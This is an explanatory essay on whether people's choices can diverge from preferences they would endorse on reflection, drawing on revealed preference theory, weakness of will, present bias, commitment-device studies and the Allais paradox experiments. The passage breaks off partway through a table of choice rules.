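# Whether an agent's behaviour can diverge from the preferences it would endorse on reflection

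## What does it mean to act against a preference one would endorse on reflection?

People sometimes do things that they would reject if they thought them over. The usual example is a smoker who says she wants to stop and then lights a cigarette. Philosophers, economists and psychologists describe such cases in incompatible ways, and they disagree mostly about what a preference is and whether it can differ from what a person does. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimates that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022, and that 67.7% of them wanted to quit, 53.3% tried during the year, and 8.8% stopped for six months or more.

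On one reading, the smoker prefers to smoke, whatever she says. She knows the consequences and thinks smoking is worth it. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built a model of this kind in 1988. In Gruber and Köszegi's (2001) summary, people recognise that a good is addictive but may consume it anyway, because they gain more from it than they will lose through future addiction. On the other reading, she prefers to stop and acts against her preference. Harris, Gerstenblüth and Triunfo (2018) recall in *The cigarette smoker as two-self economic man* that three months before Becker and Murphy's article appeared, the US Surgeon General had described smoking as compulsive behaviour, driven by urges that could defeat repeated attempts to quit.

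Economists can also model the second reading. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, changed the Becker–Murphy model only by giving smokers preferences that are inconsistent over time. The new model still yielded the predictions about forward-looking behaviour that researchers had tested, but the best tax was at least a dollar a pack higher, because smokers in the new model harm themselves in ways that a tax ought to take into account.

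If the second reading can be true, a preference is something in the agent that helps cause its choices but can exist without being reflected in them. Otherwise, a preference may be just a pattern in the agent's choices, as behaviourists about preference hold.

### Preference, choice and revealed preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". There is nothing odd about the smoker wanting both a cigarette and healthy lungs, because wanting one thing does not rank it against another. She can also have conflicting partial preferences, ranking smoking first for pleasure and stopping first for health. Almost every choice involves some conflict like this. "Preference" here means the total ranking, which takes into account everything that matters to her.

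To choose is to take one of the available options. A choice function c assigns to each set A of available options one member, c(A). A revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from such choices. If someone takes x when she could have taken y, she reveals a preference for x over y.

In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish the ranking behind a person's choices from what they call mental preferences, the person's attitudes towards the options. A person can prefer one season to another, or have views on what he would do as emperor of Rome, without facing any such choice. Standard economics assumes that the ranking behind a person's choices matches his mental preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states.

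Choices reveal a ranking only if they hang together. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is a choice axiom, meaning a rule of consistency that a set of choices may satisfy or break. In the strict form given in the encyclopaedia article *Revealed Preference*, it requires that if an agent chooses x when y is available, the agent never chooses y when x is available. In symbols, for any sets A and B that both contain x and y, where x and y are different options:

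if c(A) = x, then c(B) ≠ y.

Suppose that two smokers, Ann and Ben, face every combination of three options: a cigarette, a piece of nicotine gum, and going without.

| Available | Ann takes | Ben takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cigarette, gum, going without | cigarette | cigarette |
| cigarette, gum | cigarette | gum |
| cigarette, going without | cigarette | cigarette |
| gum, going without | gum | gum |

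Ann satisfies the axiom. She always takes the cigarette if there is one, and otherwise takes the gum if there is any. Her choices reveal a ranking of cigarette first, gum second and going without last. Ben violates the axiom. He takes the cigarette from the full set but the gum from the pair, even though both were available each time, so no single ranking fits both choices.

Rubinstein and Salant point out that the order of the questions matters for a chooser like Ben. If someone offers him all three options at once, he ends up with the cigarette. If someone first asks whether he will go without, and offers the other two only if he declines, he ends up with the gum. Real people are often less consistent than Ben. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) says that a person who faces the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes will choose differently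 about a quarter of the time.

Whether choices violate the axiom also depends on how one describes the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken an apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices have the same formal pattern as Ben's. The violation disappears if taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two pieces count as different options. Any choices could be reconciled with the axiom in this way, so Sugden asks for an explanation of why, from the chooser's own point of view, an option's value should depend on what else is available. Erna's explanation is that she is being polite.

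Breaking the weak axiom is therefore different from acting against one's considered view. Erna breaks it, on the plainest description of the options, but would stand by what she did. Ann satisfies it perfectly, though her choices don't show whether she is glad to be a smoker. Rubinstein and Salant give the extreme example of an imaginary person who has a clear idea of what he desires but, through some fault in his mental "operating system", consistently picks whatever satisfies it least. An observer could easily fit a ranking to his choices, but it would be the reverse of his own.

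### Reflective preference and its near neighbours

A reflective preference is one an agent would endorse after reflection under stated conditions, such as more time, true information or better reasoning. Suppose Ann takes a cigarette when she could have refrained. She acts against her reflective preference if, after such reflection, she would prefer to go without it.

Several ideas in the literature are similar to this one. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes informed preferences, which are those a person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with "normative preferences", which represent the person's actual interests. Normative preferences differ slightly from those a person would endorse on reflection,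 because she might have an interest that she would never endorse however long she thought. Second-order preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, such as an addict's preference not to prefer smoking. A person can have one without much reflection, for instance because everyone around her disapproves of cigarettes.

People most often misidentify a gap between choice and reflective preference by looking only at what someone says. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Tom Stafford imagines someone who talks at length about his love of classical music while his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. His talk expresses a stated preference and his listening a revealed one, but the mismatch does not settle what he would endorse on reflection. He may be showing off, and he might still prefer Taylor Swift after thinking about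 it honestly. Harsanyi adds that people who pretend to have a fashionable taste sometimes convince themselves that they have it.

The same doubt applies to the smoking survey, where VanFrank and colleagues warn that respondents may have given the answers they thought desirable. Harsanyi looks for signs that an addict's wish to stop is serious, such as a willingness to seek medical help. Among the American smokers who tried to quit, 38.3% used counselling or medication. This figure is only a rough guide to how many seriously wanted to stop, because it also depends on access to treatment.

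An agent's behaviour diverges from her reflective preference only if it conflicts with what she would endorse on reflection at the time she acts. Someone who loved a dish at twenty and cannot stand it at sixty has changed his taste but followed his preference at both ages. In Ann's case, what matters is what she would endorse if she reflected when she lights the cigarette, and a resolution she made last year is at best evidence of that. Some reversals seem too quick to be changes of taste. Sugden gives the example of Jane, who strongly prefers pasta for dinner at ten in the morning and strongly prefers chicken at half past ten, for no apparent reason. One could credit her with two successive preferences, or doubt that she has a settled preference at all. A smoker who resolves to quit every morning and wants a cigarette every evening is harder to classify because her reversals are so regular.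 Whether she acts against a reflective preference depends on what she would conclude if she thought it through in the evening.

A choice forced by a lack of options can still be one the agent would endorse on reflection. Stafford retells a story from Tom Slee's book *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart* (2006), in which a man falls down a deep well and his friend offers to throw him a rope for a million dollars. The man pays. He would have preferred a free rope, but given the options he had, he would endorse paying however long he reflected.

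Slee draws a subtler case from George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. A buyer would pay $14,000 for a sound car and $10,000 for one with hidden defects, but she cannot tell them apart. If she assumes the odds are even and offers $12,000, the owners of sound cars, who want at least $14,000, refuse to sell. She can work this out before she leaves home, and she still goes to buy a defective car that she does not want. Her purchase reveals that she preferred this car to her other available options, but not whether she would have preferred a sound car at a price she would have been happy to pay.

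Smoking can have this structure too. Perhaps Ann would most like to stop without withdrawal, would next like to go on smoking, and would least like to stop and go through withdrawal. If only the last two options are open to her, then saying "I want to stop" and continuing to smoke both accurately express the same ranking, and she hasn't acted against her preferences.

### What "on reflection" requires

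A claim about what someone would prefer on reflection is a claim about what she would prefer under certain conditions, so it has no definite content until someone specifies those conditions. Harsanyi accepts that informed preferences are therefore theoretical constructs, which nobody can observe directly the way one can observe a purchase.

Writers set quite different conditions for a preference to count as one a person would endorse on reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires thorough deliberation with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. David Gauthier requires preferences to be "stable under experience and reflection", a test Sugden adopts for what he calls considered preferences. This test does not depend on what a person would want if she knew the truth about the world.

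Changing the conditions of reflection can reverse the preference a person would endorse. Suppose that Ann smokes and does not know she has an incurable disease that will kill her within months. If she thinks calmly with her current beliefs, she concludes that she should stop smoking. If she learned all the facts, she might well decide not to bother. Both are preferences she would have "on reflection". People reflecting under the same conditions can also reach different answers. Harsanyi expects most dying patients in severe pain to go on wanting their painkillers even where there is a risk of addiction, but he notes that Freud refused strong ones in his last illness so that he could think clearly.

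Much depends on how far the imagined reflection is from anything the agent could do, and three grades are worth keeping apart.

The most modest standard requires only reflection the agent could do now, given a quiet hour and the knowledge and skill she already has. Harsanyi's drug addict has already done this reflection. He considers the relevant facts carefully and decides that he would be much better off without the drug, but he seldom has the willpower to resist when the urge comes. Harsanyi takes the decision to quit as the addict's real preference, provided the addict seems serious about it.

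A more demanding kind of reflection is the kind the agent could do if someone taught or informed him. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it is the best treatment. B would do very little for him, and the drug he needs is A. Ron could think for a week without coming to prefer A, though a doctor could quickly change his mind.

Teaching does not always work so quickly. Beshears and colleagues report that American workers on average rate their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. They also report that when Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, wiping out employees' retirement savings, workers at other firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employer's stock. Those workers may still have been able to learn that it was the riskier investment, but news of the bankruptcies was evidently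 not enough to teach them.

Some claims about reflective preference go further and appeal to reflection that the agent could not carry out even with the best available teaching. Saving for retirement is again an example. At the end of 2005 American savers could choose among 8,454 registered mutual funds, and to divide their money in the best way they would have had to weigh the chances of unemployment, illness, divorce and much else over perhaps forty years. Nobody can do that calculation. Yet a saver may care a good deal about the result, and one can still ask whether she prefers the allocation that flawless reasoning would pick, even though she could neither find it nor recognise it. Arneson's conditions, taken literally, require reflection of this kind, as do some theories that define a person's good by what an idealised self would want.

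Evidence about one grade does not carry over to another. Smokers break resolutions they have thought about carefully, but that is no reason to think that Ron already prefers medicine A. And if a minute with a doctor would persuade Ron to prefer it, it does not follow that a saver has any preference about a portfolio that no human could work out.

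## What makes people act against preferences they would endorse?

Ron, who asks for the wrong medicine, and Harsanyi's drug addict, who has decided to stop and takes the drug anyway, both act against what they would prefer on reflection. Ron needs only a fact to correct his choice, but the addict already has the facts. What reflection would have to change therefore depends on the cause of the divergence, and philosophers and economists have described several quite different causes.

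### False belief

The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the simplest case in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, he does something he would reject as soon as he knew what was in the bottle. On reflection, he would have to correct one belief, but his taste for gin could stay the same.

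Williams finds it very odd to say that a man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink it. Yet if the man does drink it, we can explain his action in the ordinary way, by his wanting gin and thinking that this was gin. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink it, although he acts rationally relative to his false belief. On Williams's account, a desire gives someone no reason to do something if the desire depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that doing it would satisfy the desire. The petrol case fits either condition, depending on how we describe the desire. We could say that the man wants to drink what is in this bottle, a desire he would lose if he learned the truth, or that he wants gin, a desire he would keep but that petrol won't satisfy. Describing him as wanting gin is more useful here because he would still want it after learning the truth.

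Some mistakes are harder to correct than the one about the bottle. Williams points out that a person may pursue something because he hasn't sufficiently imagined what it would be like, and may lose the desire once he does. Someone might plan for years to retire to a village by the sea, then lose interest after picturing a wet February day there. A friend couldn't have corrected him in a sentence, because he had no particular fact wrong. An agent would discover other errors only if he had more skill.

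Williams also thinks reflection is limited because it has to start from what the person already cares about. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams counts loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects as motives, along with desires, but none of Owen's motives would lead him to enlist, even after reflection. If Williams is right, Owen does not act against a reflective preference by staying out of the army.

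### Inattention and habit

A person can know everything relevant to a choice but not have it in mind when she acts. For example, a woman means to stop at the pharmacy on her way home, but she drives her usual route and arrives without the medicine. She would endorse the detour, and she could have made it without any change in her beliefs or values if she had thought of it at the right junction.

Habit is a less clear case, because an automatic act isn't necessarily one that the agent would reject on reflection. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw on a behavioural science model that divides motivation into reflective processes, such as conscious attitudes and beliefs, and automatic ones, such as emotional reactions and habits. Suppose Ann lights a cigarette whenever she answers the phone. She may never have compared smoking during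 calls with not smoking during them. If she did, she might decide that she enjoys those cigarettes and wants to keep smoking them.

Franklin and colleagues define "preference" broadly enough to cover unconscious and automatic processes that produce liking or disliking. In their sense, Ann's habit might be a preference, and if she would disown it on reflection, she has two preferences that conflict. If a preference is instead a total ranking, the habit causes her behaviour without involving her preferences. The choice of description matters little compared with whether she would smoke during calls if she paid attention to what she was doing.

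### Weakness of will

Some people know the facts, have them in mind, conclude that one option is better, and take the other. Plato's Socrates denied that this could happen. The American philosopher Donald Davidson was certain that it did, but in 1970 he set out why it looks impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives his definition: an agent acts incontinently in doing b if he does b intentionally, believes that he could do a instead, and judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do a. Davidson then states two principles that most people would find plausible:

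- P1: someone who wants to do a more than b, and thinks he is free to do either, will do a if he intentionally does one of the two.
- P2: someone who judges a to be the better thing to do also wants to do a more than b.

A man watching television late at night judges that it would be better to go to bed. By P2, he wants to go to bed more than he wants to keep watching. By P1, if he intentionally does one or the other, he goes to bed. So he can't intentionally keep watching, yet people in his position often seem to do so.

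Davidson keeps both principles and examines the man's judgement more closely. When we weigh things up, he argues, we make judgements of the form "in light of this consideration, a is prima facie better than b". The programme is enjoyable, which favours staying up, and the man has work tomorrow, which favours going to bed. An all-things-considered judgement has the same form but covers every consideration the agent thinks relevant. It still describes how those considerations bear on the options, so the unconditional judgement "a is better than b" is a further step.

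The encyclopaedia article illustrates the difference with Hercule Poirot, who might see that the evidence so far points on balance to Colonel Mustard but not conclude that Mustard is the murderer, perhaps because he wants more evidence. Similarly, the man on the sofa sees that the considerations, taken together, favour going to bed, but he never concludes outright that going to bed is better. Since P2 applies only to the outright conclusion, he can go on watching without violating either principle.

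On Davidson's account, the man does not contradict himself, because the conditional judgement doesn't entail the unconditional one. He is still irrational, because he violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, the principle that people should perform the action they judge best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. He has a reason to watch television, since he enjoys it, but in his own view he has no reason to watch it rather than go to bed. Davidson says that such a person finds something "essentially surd" in his own behaviour, meaning that he can't make sense of it.

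If Davidson is right, more time to think would not obviously help someone who acts against their better judgement, since they have already weighed the reasons. They would have to draw the conclusion their assessment supports, and then act on it.

Many philosophers doubt that Davidson's account covers every case. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early with a clear head. A friend assumes that Sam must have thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid enough to think that, and that he is drinking even though he thinks it would be best to abstain. He seems to have reached an outright conclusion against drinking while he drinks, which Davidson's principles rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out that nothing in the story supports the reply that Sam is still making up his mind.

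Alfred Mele argues that people can act against their better judgment because how strongly someone desires something may not match how highly he values it. For instance, a reward that seems close can attract someone more strongly than he thinks, on reflection, it should. This seems to me the natural explanation when someone drinks a glass of wine already poured, despite judging that he shouldn't.

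If a desire completely conflicts with what the agent thinks of its object, acting on it starts to look like compulsion. Critics of Mele ask whether someone who is horrified by what she finds herself doing is acting freely.

The philosopher Richard Holton disagrees with the traditional definition of weakness of will. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* quotes him as saying that the central cases are ones in which people "fail to act on their intentions". He thinks temptation typically changes a person's judgement about what is best. For example, someone who has resolved to skip dessert may decide, when the trolley arrives, that tonight is an exception. If she then eats the cake, she breaks her resolution but does what she judges best at the time. Whether she also acts against a reflective preference depends on whether her new judgement would survive a few minutes of honest thought.

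### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will describes the conflict without relying on a judgement about what is best. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the first-order desire that moves him to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. It is a second-order volition if the person also wants that first-order desire to be his will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand them, but does not want the craving to make him take the drug.

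Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to be free of that desire. When he takes the drug, Frankfurt thinks, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him "is a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition, and a "wanton", who never considers which of his desires should move him. All three take the same drug, but only the unwilling addict acts against a preference about his own motives. More information would not help him, since his craving has to change. The wanton has no such preference, but he might form one if he reflected, so his never having objected to taking the drug doesn't show that he would endorse it.

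The lecture notes raise the question of why one should stop at second-order preferences. A man with a strict upbringing might wish that he had no desire to dance, and also wish that he were not the sort of person who minded having it. A higher-order preference is not necessarily closer to what he would endorse. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. The unwilling addict's wish to be rid of his craving is a reflective preference only if he would still have that wish after thinking about it and where it came from. Most people would expect the addict's wish to pass this test, but would be less sure about the dancer's wish to lose his desire to dance.

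### Present bias

Economists usually model broken plans as a matter of timing. In the standard model of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, set out for three periods, a person in the first period values a stream of consumption x₁, x₂, x₃ at

u(x₁) + β[δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃)].

Here u measures how much she values consumption in a given period, δ is an ordinary discount factor applied once for each period of delay, and β multiplies the value of every future period. She discounts in the ordinary way if β is 1 and has a present bias if β is below 1.

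Suppose β is 0.6 and there is no other discounting, so δ is 1. A person can choose 100 units of value at one date or 150 a week later.

| When she compares them | Value of the 100 | Value of the 150 | She prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A year ahead | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.6 × 150 = 90 | 150 |
| When the 100 is available now | 100 | 0.6 × 150 = 90 | 100 |

A year ahead, both rewards are in the future, so β shrinks them by the same proportion and she plans to wait. When the 100 becomes available, β shrinks only the 150, so she takes the 100. She would reverse her plan in the same way for any smaller reward between 90 and 150.

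Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal, however impatient she is. If she discounted by a factor of δ per week and had no present bias, she would compare 100 with 150δ on the day, and 100δ⁵² with 150δ⁵³ a year ahead. The year-ahead values are the on-the-day values multiplied by δ⁵², so she would rank the options the same way both times.

Her response to the reversal depends on whether she expects it. Economists call her naive if she expects to stick to her plan, and sophisticated if she correctly predicts that she won't. A year ahead, a sophisticated agent with these numbers would give up as much as 30 units to bind herself to waiting, because the 150 is then worth 90 to her and the 100 she would otherwise take is worth 60. A naive agent would give up nothing, because she expects to wait anyway.

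The model does not determine which of the two rankings she would endorse on reflection. Economists often favour the ranking she has in advance. One argument for this is that she gives extra weight to whichever day it currently is, so it is hard to see what about that day could justify the extra weight. If she would accept that argument with the 100 in front of her, taking the money goes against her reflective preference. But one could reply that when she planned a year ago, she did not know how much she would want the money now.

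Someone with no present bias could make the same choices if each promised payment had a 60% chance of coming through, independently of the other, and she cared only about the average payout. With 100 in hand, she would compare it with a 60% chance of 150, worth 90 on average, and take the 100. Choosing between the two promises a year ahead, she would compare 60 with 90 and pick the 150. She would have good reasons for both choices and would stand by them.

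But she would not want to commit to the 150 in advance. Keeping her options open lets her take the 100 if it comes through and wait for the 150 if it doesn't. That is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 150 = 96 on average, compared with 90 if she commits. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) makes the general point that people who foresee temptation will pay to commit themselves in advance, while people who discount the future because it is uncertain prefer flexibility.

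### What commitment devices reveal

A commitment device is a way of binding oneself in advance, such as keeping no junk food in the house or going to a casino without a credit card. These devices interest economists partly because, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out, a person's actions do not show which plans they abandoned. When people give something up to restrict their own future choices, it looks like "smoking gun" evidence that they expect to abandon a plan. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise describes how researchers have treated demand for commitment as evidence that people foresee their own reversals.

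In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested that inference on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Someone with no self-control problem gains nothing by choosing the conditional payment, but 64% chose it when it required 8 visits, 49% when it required 12 and 32% when it required 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit payment made 3.51 more visits on average.

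But the researchers also offered members contracts that paid $80 only if they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, which someone trying to overcome a reluctance to exercise wouldn't need. Carrera and colleagues argue that many participants misjudged what the contracts were worth, or tended to accept whatever unusual offer they were given. When the researchers told some members how often they had gone in the past, and that people at that gym tended to overestimate their future visits, those members became more aware of their self-control problems and *less* likely to take a contract to exercise more.

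A different measure gave better evidence that people want to change their own future behaviour. The researchers asked members how often they would go if they received a given sum per visit, and how much they would pay for that incentive. Someone who expects to make eight visits and doesn't want to change how often she goes should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. On average, members offered $1.78 more than this benchmark for each additional visit the incentive would produce, so they were willing to pay to make themselves exercise more.

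Members still underestimated their present bias. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average member had a β of 0.55 but believed it to be 0.84. Offered 100 now or 150 next week, she would value the 150 at 82.5 and take the 100. If asked beforehand, she would expect to value the 150 at 126 and wait, so she would see no need for a commitment device despite her large present bias.

Even people who bind themselves to a plan may choose the wrong terms. In Anett John's *When Commitment Fails*, low-income customers designed their own savings plans and chose their own penalties for missing payments. The accounts raised average bank savings a good deal, but 55% of the customers defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too low to make them keep up their payments.

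In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) studied people who mostly turned commitment down. Their trial involved about 4,500 customers of a Mexico City pawn lender. Customers typically hand over gold, borrow 70% of its value for three months, and lose the gold and any money already repaid if they default. One group got this usual contract, which has no fixed payment schedule. A second group had to pay in three monthly instalments, with a 2% fee on late payments, and a third could choose between the two contracts.

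Compulsory instalments cut the chance of default by 7.7 percentage points, or 17.5%, and borrowers' financial costs by 19%. Only 11% of borrowers who had a choice took the instalments. By comparing the three groups, the researchers estimated that instalments would also save money for people who would have declined them, 192 pesos on average.

DiTraglia and colleagues think overconfidence is a more likely explanation for the refusals than impatience or a willingness to pay for flexibility, though they can't establish it. Borrowers put their chance of repaying at 92% on average, while 44% of the lender's loans ended in default. The researchers calculate that impatience could explain the refusals only with discount rates above 1,000%, and allowing for travel costs and the value of ready cash did not reverse the result. If overconfidence is the explanation, these borrowers resemble the man with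 the petrol more than they resemble Sam, because they turn down help with a problem they don't believe they have. Reflection would then have to correct a belief about themselves. The late fee may also have helped by reminding people to pay, in which case some of the defaults came from inattention.

Overconfidence can look like present bias in other settings too. Someone who puts off a task until next week may be giving too much weight to today's comfort, or may wrongly expect to have more time next week. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (2020) separated these explanations by examining how people responded to information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of broken plans and were consistent with people being too optimistic about how much free time they would have.

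### Did the agent simply want it more at the time?

A sceptic can reply that in all of these cases the agent simply wanted what she chose more at the time, and that talk of her better judgement describes no real preference. On this view, Sam wanted the wine more than a clear head, and the woman who chose the 100 wanted it more than the 150.

"Wanted it more" could mean that this desire was the one that moved the agent to act. If so, the sceptic is right about every intentional action, but hasn't ruled out a gap between what the agent does and what they would endorse on reflection. Frankfurt already assumes that the unwilling addict's craving is the desire that moves him. To rule out the gap, the sceptic must also claim that the agent valued the option more at the time, and that could be false.

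This reply fits the false-belief cases poorly. The man who drank petrol wanted gin, and he did not value petrol any more while drinking it than he had before. The sceptic can say that the man preferred "what he took to be gin", but this explains the choice by a belief, which is awkward for anyone who wants to define preference by choice alone. The reply also does not fit the woman who drove past the pharmacy, because she never compared going home with fetching her medicine.

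The sceptic's reply works much better for present bias, because according to the model the agent really does prefer the 100 when it is in front of her. It also fits Holton's account of temptation, since the diner who makes an exception for cake judges at that moment that the cake is worth it. In both cases the sceptic correctly describes the agent's preference at the time, but it remains open whether she would endorse that preference if she thought about it then.

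Weakness of will is the most disputed case. The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave an argument for doubting that people freely act against what they sincerely judge they ought to do. He held that someone who sincerely judges "I ought to do a" must also accept the command "let me do a", and that sincerely accepting a command to oneself means obeying it if one can. So a person who fails to act either could not have done so or did not really make the judgement. Hare thought that Medea, for example, was literally unable to resist her passions. Other people, in his view, do not really make the judgement, because when they say "I ought to stop" they mean only that most people would say they ought to.

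Sometimes people can't stop themselves, and sometimes they are only repeating other people's opinions about what is right, but these explanations don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin describes taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner when there is exactly one for each guest. He does not snatch the ice cream or wolf it down. People often succumb to temptation, he says, "with calm and even with finesse". Nothing suggests that he was unable to stop at one portion, and he may have disapproved of greed himself rather than merely repeating other people's opinion of it.

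A judgement about which action is best can normally guide action and still sometimes fail to. Hare seems too pessimistic in fearing that, if we accept that people can act against such judgements, judging an action best would have no more to do with performing it than judging a stone to be the roundest nearby has to do with picking it up.

Regret is weak evidence against the sceptic. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home because the forecast is good may regret it when it rains, even though she would make the same decision again on the same information. A drinker who regrets last night's wine does so when the pleasure is over and he has a headache. The sceptic can say that the drinker preferred drinking last night and prefers sobriety this morning, and that the later preference has no special authority.

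Self-binding is a little stronger as evidence that people act against preferences they would endorse, at least when the person understands what she is agreeing to. It is hard to explain why she would pay to remove an option if she expected to choose well with it available. But she pays while she is planning, and a sceptic can reply that her preferences will be different later. The gym members' extra $1.78 per visit counts against each of them having a single, unchanging ranking, but it doesn't show what a member would endorse on a cold evening when she has decided to stay at home.

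Better evidence would have to come from the moment of choice. Sam's remark is useful because he makes it while he is drinking. Hare could still suspect him of repeating what sensible people say about wine, but that suspicion would be much harder to sustain if Sam then asked his friend to take the bottle away.

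## Do people change their choices when shown that they break rules they accept?

In laboratory experiments, economists and psychologists let people make choices that break a rule of consistency, show them the conflict, and let them choose again. If people accept the rule and then change their choices, their first choices seem to have gone against a preference they hold on reflection. Most of these experiments use lotteries, because it is easy to state the rules exactly and to pay people according to their choices.

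### Savage's reversal

In May 1952, at a conference in Paris on choice under risk, the French economist Maurice Allais put some imaginary lotteries to the American statistician Leonard Savage. In the dollar version common today, one has to choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing
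- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing

Many people choose A because they don't want to risk a guaranteed fortune, then choose D because 10% and 11% feel much the same and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million. Savage made the same choices, although together they break the sure-thing principle, which was part of his own theory. The principle says that an outcome that is the same whichever option is taken should not affect the choice.

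The conflict is easier to see if each lottery is a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so by the sure-thing principle they should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Anyone who follows the principle and chooses A over B must therefore also choose C over D.

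Expected utility theory, which Savage was defending, gives the same result. In that theory, a person values a lottery by averaging the utilities of its prizes, each weighted by its probability. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Someone who prefers A to B has

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Someone who prefers D to C has

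0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other, so no utilities fit both choices, however cautious the person is.

After thinking about the lotteries again, Savage still preferred A to B but switched from D to C. "I have corrected an error," he wrote in 1954, in a passage that Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) quote at the start of *When Choices Are Mistakes*. He granted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense cannot be wrong, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense.

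Allais thought taking A and D was reasonable. Someone who takes B instead of A gives up a certain fortune for a gamble, and would feel dreadful if ticket 1 came up. Someone choosing between C and D will probably win nothing anyway, so one more losing ticket hardly matters. On this view, tickets 12 to 100 matter because they determine what a person gives up by taking the risk. A person who still found this argument convincing after seeing the table would not be acting against a reflective preference by choosing A and D.

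Savage's own change of mind is weak evidence, since he had a theory to defend. In 1968 the researcher Kenneth MacCrimmon gave other people decisions in which they were likely to break several rules, discussed the violations with them, and let them revise their answers. Participants tended to find transitivity compelling and to want to correct their violations of it. But they were discussing their mistakes face to face with an expert on decisions, which may have made it hard to keep their original answers.

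In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 participants to make Allais-type choices. Those who had followed the sure-thing principle then read an argument for breaking it, and those who had broken it read an argument for following it. When the participants chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. Researchers often took this result to show that Allais was right, although the sample was small and the stakes were hypothetical.

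Neither experiment established beforehand whether people accepted the rule in general. Someone who changes an answer after hearing an argument may have accepted the rule all along, or may have just been persuaded by the argument. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked people to rate their agreement with written rules from zero to ten, but they didn't show anyone the mismatch between those ratings and their choices.

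### Asking people first which rules they accept

Nielsen and Rehbeck designed their experiment to fill this gap. They recruited 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, and paid them about $14 on average. The amount each person received depended partly on their decisions.

In the first stage, participants decided whether to have each of a series of rules applied on their behalf or to choose for themselves. Diagrams explained the rules using coloured circles, each standing for an unknown lottery with prizes of up to $30. Suppose a participant accepted transitivity and later chose red over blue and blue over green. If the choice between red and green counted for payment, she would automatically get red. Accepting a rule therefore meant giving up a choice, which people are usually reluctant to do.

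The list contained six standard choice axioms and an unappealing opposite for each. Under the opposite of transitivity, the same participant would get green rather than red. The list also included six meaningless rules to make people less likely to notice the pairs.

| Rule | What it requires | Wanted the rule | Wanted its opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | Take a lottery that gives at least as good a chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 9% |
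| Consistency | If you take x over y once, always do so | 85% | 5% |
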